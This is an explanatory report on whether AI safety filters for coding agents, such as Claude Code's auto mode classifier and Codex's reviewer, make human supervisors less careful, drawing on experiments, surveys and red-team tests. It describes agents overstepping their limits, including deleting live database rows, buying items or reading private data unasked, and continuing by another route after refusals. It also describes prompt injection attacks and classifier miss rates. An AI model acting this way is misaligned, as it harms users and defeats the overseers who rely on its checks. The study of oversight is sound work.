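Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

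The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only the testers, by only auto mode, or by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
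| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts, could explain the drop. But after 50 harmless prompts, a person has also learned to expect harmless ones, which is closer to automation complacency, and a dangerous command has become a rare target. A break would help someone who is tired but would do less for someone who has learned to expect nothing dangerous.

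Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, in which case some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than time spent working.

Loafing in response to the filter cannot explain any of these results, including the testers' low catch rate, because Anthropic did not tell the testers about the filter. As far as they knew, they were the only check on the commands.

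### How much the person adds

If a command runs only when both the tester and the classifier allow it, the two together stop 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%), and the two together would have stopped 90.5% of all commands.

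A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if every command were different. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If the 116 misses came from a few commands that many testers saw, the evidence for overlap is weaker. Some overlap is plausible, because a command that looks harmless to a classifier may also look harmless to a person.

The overlap matters less than the testers' low catch rate. A person who caught 70% of the classifier's misses would raise the joint catch rate from its 89% alone to about 97%. If a filter makes people less careful, the loss in detection is therefore small for people like these testers and much larger for a developer who reads every prompt closely.

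Auto mode does not combine the two checks in this way. When the classifier allows a command, the command runs without a prompt, so the user cannot catch the six. The user may instead see some of the commands that the classifier blocked. If a product sent every blocked command to a person for a final decision, and that person answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 and only 137 would stay blocked. The two layers together would then do slightly worse than the person alone.

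A warning that a filter had blocked the command would probably make people look harder, but it would not make them reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people approved 46% of the overreaching actions that a model had referred to them, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action themselves. Both companies limit users' ability to override a block. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request. Codex lets a user approve a denied action for one retry, but the automatic reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse it.

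### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic's experiment compares a person against a filter but does not measure how either affects the other. Its main gap for the question of reduced effort is that it had no group who knew a filter was running. Such a group could show whether people check less when they have a filter to rely on.

The testers also had less at stake than most developers. They were not working on their own code, and a dangerous command in a test environment may not have seemed dangerous. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%, though the testers may have been more careful because they knew about the evaluation.

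Real users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant by their instructions. A tester who faces a planted command in an unfamiliar project lacks this advantage. When Anthropic examined the cases the classifier had missed, it found that in most of them the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) had not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Real users might catch many of these misses if they read the prompt, so the overlap in the experiment may be larger than it would be in real work.

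Anthropic also makes the classifier, designed the comparison and published the results. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error. The missing figure is unlikely to change the result, because the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier test and people who approve nearly everything probably raised few false alarms. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is also large enough to allow for the other limitations.

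### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

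These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions its monitoring flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, then 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions would contain severe harm, making auto mode slightly worse. If it flagged both at the same rate, auto mode's advantage would be as large as it looks.

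Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a production system has good reason to switch to manual approval, as Anthropic advises. Manual sessions would then contain more dangerous work and more severe harm, even if people and the filter were equally good at preventing harm. Users may instead have trusted auto mode with longer and more ambitious tasks, which could bias the comparison the other way. An experiment that assigned the mode at random would separate the effect of the mode from the effect of users' choices.

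### Tests and criticism from outside

The strongest independent challenge to auto mode came in April 2026, before Anthropic made it the default. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits, such as which resources the agent could touch, were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode did not send to the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

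Ji and colleagues do not think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. Their result matters for double checking because they found errors that only a person could catch. Claude Code used to ask before each file edit, but in auto mode these edits run unchecked until somebody reviews the finished code. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a command would discard unsaved work, so the miss rate may have fallen.

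The programmer and blogger Simon Willison responded to the tester experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the day after Anthropic published it. He agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a project's instructions might tell the agent to run a package that secretly steals data, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it. He asked for more independent confirmation and preferred to run agents without access to anything they could damage.

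Anthropic had already commissioned some outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks on Claude models succeeded with the permission checks turned off, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the checks' effectiveness. In the same evaluation, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without Codex's automatic reviewer and 5.83% succeeded with it, so the reviewer appears to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

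### From approving to interrupting

A developer can supervise a coding agent by approving each action, or by watching it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users relied less on approving each action and more on interrupting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops.

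Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than simply stopped supervising. The news site The Decoder was more sceptical, under the heading "Experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still left 91% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that its default settings push new users towards approving each action.

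Users' reasons for interrupting also suggest that many interruptions are not safety checks. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. An interruption can redirect an agent that is heading the wrong way, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can react.

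The data end before Anthropic introduced auto mode, so users who turned off approval were not relying on its classifier. Their attention had already shifted from individual actions to the overall direction of the work. The classifier may speed up this shift by letting people supervise less closely. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three customers, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, described running three or four sessions at once and checking in only when needed. If users also interrupt less because they trust the classifier, they lose a check that works differently and might catch different errors.

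### Changes to production systems

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Its engineers wrote that for someone who already approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". To beat the classifier, a careful person would have to catch more than 83% of real overstepping actions or more than 89% of the planted commands. The testers fell far short of both figures, even early in their sessions, so the recommendation makes sense only for a person who knows the system, knows what they asked for and reads each command.

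Some users manually review only a small part of the work, which should limit fatigue. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each command by hand when a session touches production systems. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all coding but reviews anything that will go to colleagues, such as comments on their code.

When a user leaves auto mode, their own review replaces the classifier's instead of adding to it, and this happens where an error would do the most harm. A user can instead stay in auto mode and write rules that require a prompt for a few kinds of command, such as deployments, since Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before the classifier. For example, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A prompt that appears only a few times a day,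 for a reason the user chose, should be easier to take seriously than the fiftieth prompt of a session, but Anthropic's experiment did not test prompts of this kind.

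## Studies of people supervising AI agents

Anthropic did not tell its 1,053 testers about the safety filter, and no published experiment appears to have tested directly whether knowing about such a filter makes people less careful. In such a test, researchers would tell some users, chosen at random, that an agent has a safety filter, tell the others nothing, and measure how closely each group checks the agent. Some other experiments on people supervising agents include a safeguard that resembles a filter.

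### A model that handles routine requests

Yan's study is the closest to this report's topic. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

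Yan randomly assigned 34 people to a group that decided on all 18 actions and 44 to a group for which an AI model had screened the actions first. The second group's instructions said the assistant would handle whatever it judged to fit the request and ask when it was unsure. The model let eight actions run and sent ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Both groups therefore decided on the same seven overreaching actions, but only the second had been told about the screening.

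| | Decided on every action | Model screened first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts that overreached | 39% | 70% |
| Overreaching actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% |
| Requested actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

People with the screening model approved more of the overreaching actions, as they would if they were taking less care, and their approval rate was higher for six of the seven actions. But Yan does not report a test of this difference. A rough calculation from the spread in Yan's other comparisons suggests the true difference could be anywhere from 6 percentage points fewer approvals to 17 points more, so the result is consistent with a large loss of care or none.

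The two groups differed in the prompts they answered as well as in what they knew. People with the screening model answered fewer prompts, which should have tired them less, and a much larger share of those prompts deserved a refusal. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the other group, but the model had removed the easy prompts, which probably took less time.

Before the day began, a third group of 35 people set rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act on each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Although these rules added a layer of protection, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

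The participants' rules alone let through few overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask first", and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked them about. In 24 of 56 cases where a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take that kind of action, the participant later allowed it.

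People who had ruled out a kind of action never saw prompts for it, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants. That can explain part of the 67%, but not the drop in blocking, which counts all seven actions for everyone. Yan added 19 of the 35 people later without random assignment, but the result was similar for the original 16. Participants may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, which would resemble what Sagan called overcompensation. They may also have taken each prompt as a sign that the rules were working and the action was probably fine. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

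### Automated tests that pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, change it, run it or ask questions. They had to run a set of automated tests and could hand in the work only when these passed. The instructions said the tests covered only basic functionality.

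The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained a defect that made the tests fail, and in the remaining two a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one task with no usable outcome.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running it on an example. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

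Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Their average rating stayed close to 4 out of 5 whether or not they had fixed it, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

Activity was not a good guide either. The researchers followed each silent-defect task through the steps that usually led to a fix.

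| Step | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these steps. The largest drop came between the first step and the second, when people checked something but not anything that could have gone wrong in that particular task. They reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's bill but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

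The students who worked after a robot had a similar problem: they searched as widely as people working alone but noticed less. An experiment that counts checks, as the control room studies did, could miss this problem. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in both halves of the session, but fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves they saw which of their solutions were wrong, and their later checks were better targeted. Practice probably also helped.

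The passing tests may have made people less careful. One participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". But the automated tests ran in every task, so there was no comparison group. Without tests, people might have missed the same defects, and some would have missed the plain defects too. The study is therefore mainly evidence about supervision in general.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this holds up, seeing a filter block something could make a user more attentive for a short time, and a long run of smooth work would then make them less attentive. The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

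### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Supervision can also improve results while people notice less. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks by themselves and supervised OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, on the other eight. Participants watched a recording of the agent and could let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions.

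People supervising the agent avoided a larger share of tricks than people working alone on ten of the 16 websites, the same share on four and a smaller share on two. The article describes 14 of 16 as improvements, which seems to include the ties. Averaged across the websites, the avoidance rate was 85% for people supervising and 72% for people working alone. Only about ten or twelve people faced each trick in each condition, so the figures for single websites are rough.

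Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided the 11 tricks 98% of the time and the other five 54% of the time, so nearly all the failures under supervision occurred on the tricks Operator had asked about. People working alone avoided those five only 33% of the time.

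Participants' attention also narrowed to the path the agent took. One said of a product the agent had chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported no awareness of a trick in 66% of responses when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. The recording may partly explain this, because it showed only the pages the agent had opened. Participants also often skipped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which let them avoid tricks they had not recognised. Every website contained a trick, so the study can't show how often such cautious supervisors would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

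No group in this experiment had an extra safeguard that another group lacked, so the experiment bears only indirectly on the question of filters. People saw less of the problem themselves, but the combined result was still better because the agent was good. The mammography trials with AI did not rule out the same effect.

### Warnings that reassure people

Users can take a safeguard as a sign that a system is safe. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 online participants three tasks each with AI agents that the researchers had tampered with. In one task, a hidden instruction in a job applicant's CV made the agent favour that applicant. Participants saw one of three kinds of security warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every response, or a dialog box that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious.

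Only 24% of those shown the notice at the start noticed it. With the notice, 8.6% of people sensed that something was wrong with the agent's work, compared with 20% with the reminder and 25% with the dialog box. The dialog box helped most when its warning was easy to confirm. Detection in a web search task rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the dialog box, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

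The comparison is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The article's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall detection rate of 14.1% fits only the group sizes in the tables.

Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI agents more afterwards, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the dialog box. An IT professional who missed it said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Participants also gave the system with the dialog box high ratings for how pleasant it was to use, and Li and colleagues concluded that people appreciate a useful interruption. But the highest rating, 4.59 out of 5, came from people who had missed the attack, compared with 3.96 from those who had noticed it.

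If a warning about danger can reassure people, a statement that a filter is protecting them might reassure them even more. But every participant saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether warnings raised trust. Trust may have risen simply because the tasks seemed to go well. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed the attacks and how much they trusted the agents, rather than how much they checked. For a safety filter, the important cases are the attacks that trigger no alert, and the results do not separate these from the others.

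### What developers say about safeguards

Developers report being less careful when something else limits the damage. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 55% said they were more likely to grant an agent's request when safeguards constrained risky actions, and about 82% when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in such environments. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly.

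These survey responses are the most direct testimony that safeguards reduce checking, but much of it describes a sensible choice. A sandbox reduces the harm a missed error can do, and a developer can find out fairly easily which files and networks the agent can reach. A filter makes dangerous actions rarer, but the developer usually doesn't know by how much. Checking less is therefore more likely to be a mistake with a filter than with a sandbox, and the survey question about safeguards did not distinguish between the two.

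About 32% of respondents said they paid less attention once the agent had performed reliably several times. This is automation complacency, which can occur without a filter. About 70% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

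People may also feel that refusing a request is pointless. The interviewee who had read the horror stories once refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The collective effort model predicts that people will take less care if they feel their refusals make no difference.

The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers and did not compare people who had a filter with people who did not. It can therefore show that developers think safeguards affect their decisions, but not how large the effect is.

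### The missing experiment

A simple experiment could make the missing comparison. All participants would answer the same permission prompts, including some planted ones for dangerous commands that a real filter had wrongly allowed. Researchers would randomly split participants into two groups and tell only one that a filter had already screened the commands, so any difference between the groups would come from that knowledge. The researchers could record how long people read each prompt, whether they opened the details, and how many dangerous and harmless commands they refused. A third group could also be told how often the filter misses a dangerous command, to test whether accurate information keeps people careful.

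*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on approval screens in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on an agent's actions, using one of four screens that differed in how much they showed about the action and what led up to it. The same design could compare screens with and without a line mentioning a filter, though it would probably need more people.

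The number of participants needed depends on how many dangerous commands people catch when they believe they are the only check. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If knowing about a filter halved that rate, an experiment with one planted command per person would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it lowered the rate by a quarter, about as much as a partner reduced full cross-checks in the Berlin control room, each group would need about 1,400. But if people working alone caught half of the planted commands, about 240 per group would be enough to detect a drop of a quarter. A study of users who already approve nearly everything could therefore easily miss the effect, because their refusal rate has little room to fall.

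Yan's two groups differed both in how many prompts they answered and in what they knew about the screening. A larger experiment could vary these separately by telling some people about a filter but still having them answer every prompt, and giving others fewer prompts without telling them why.
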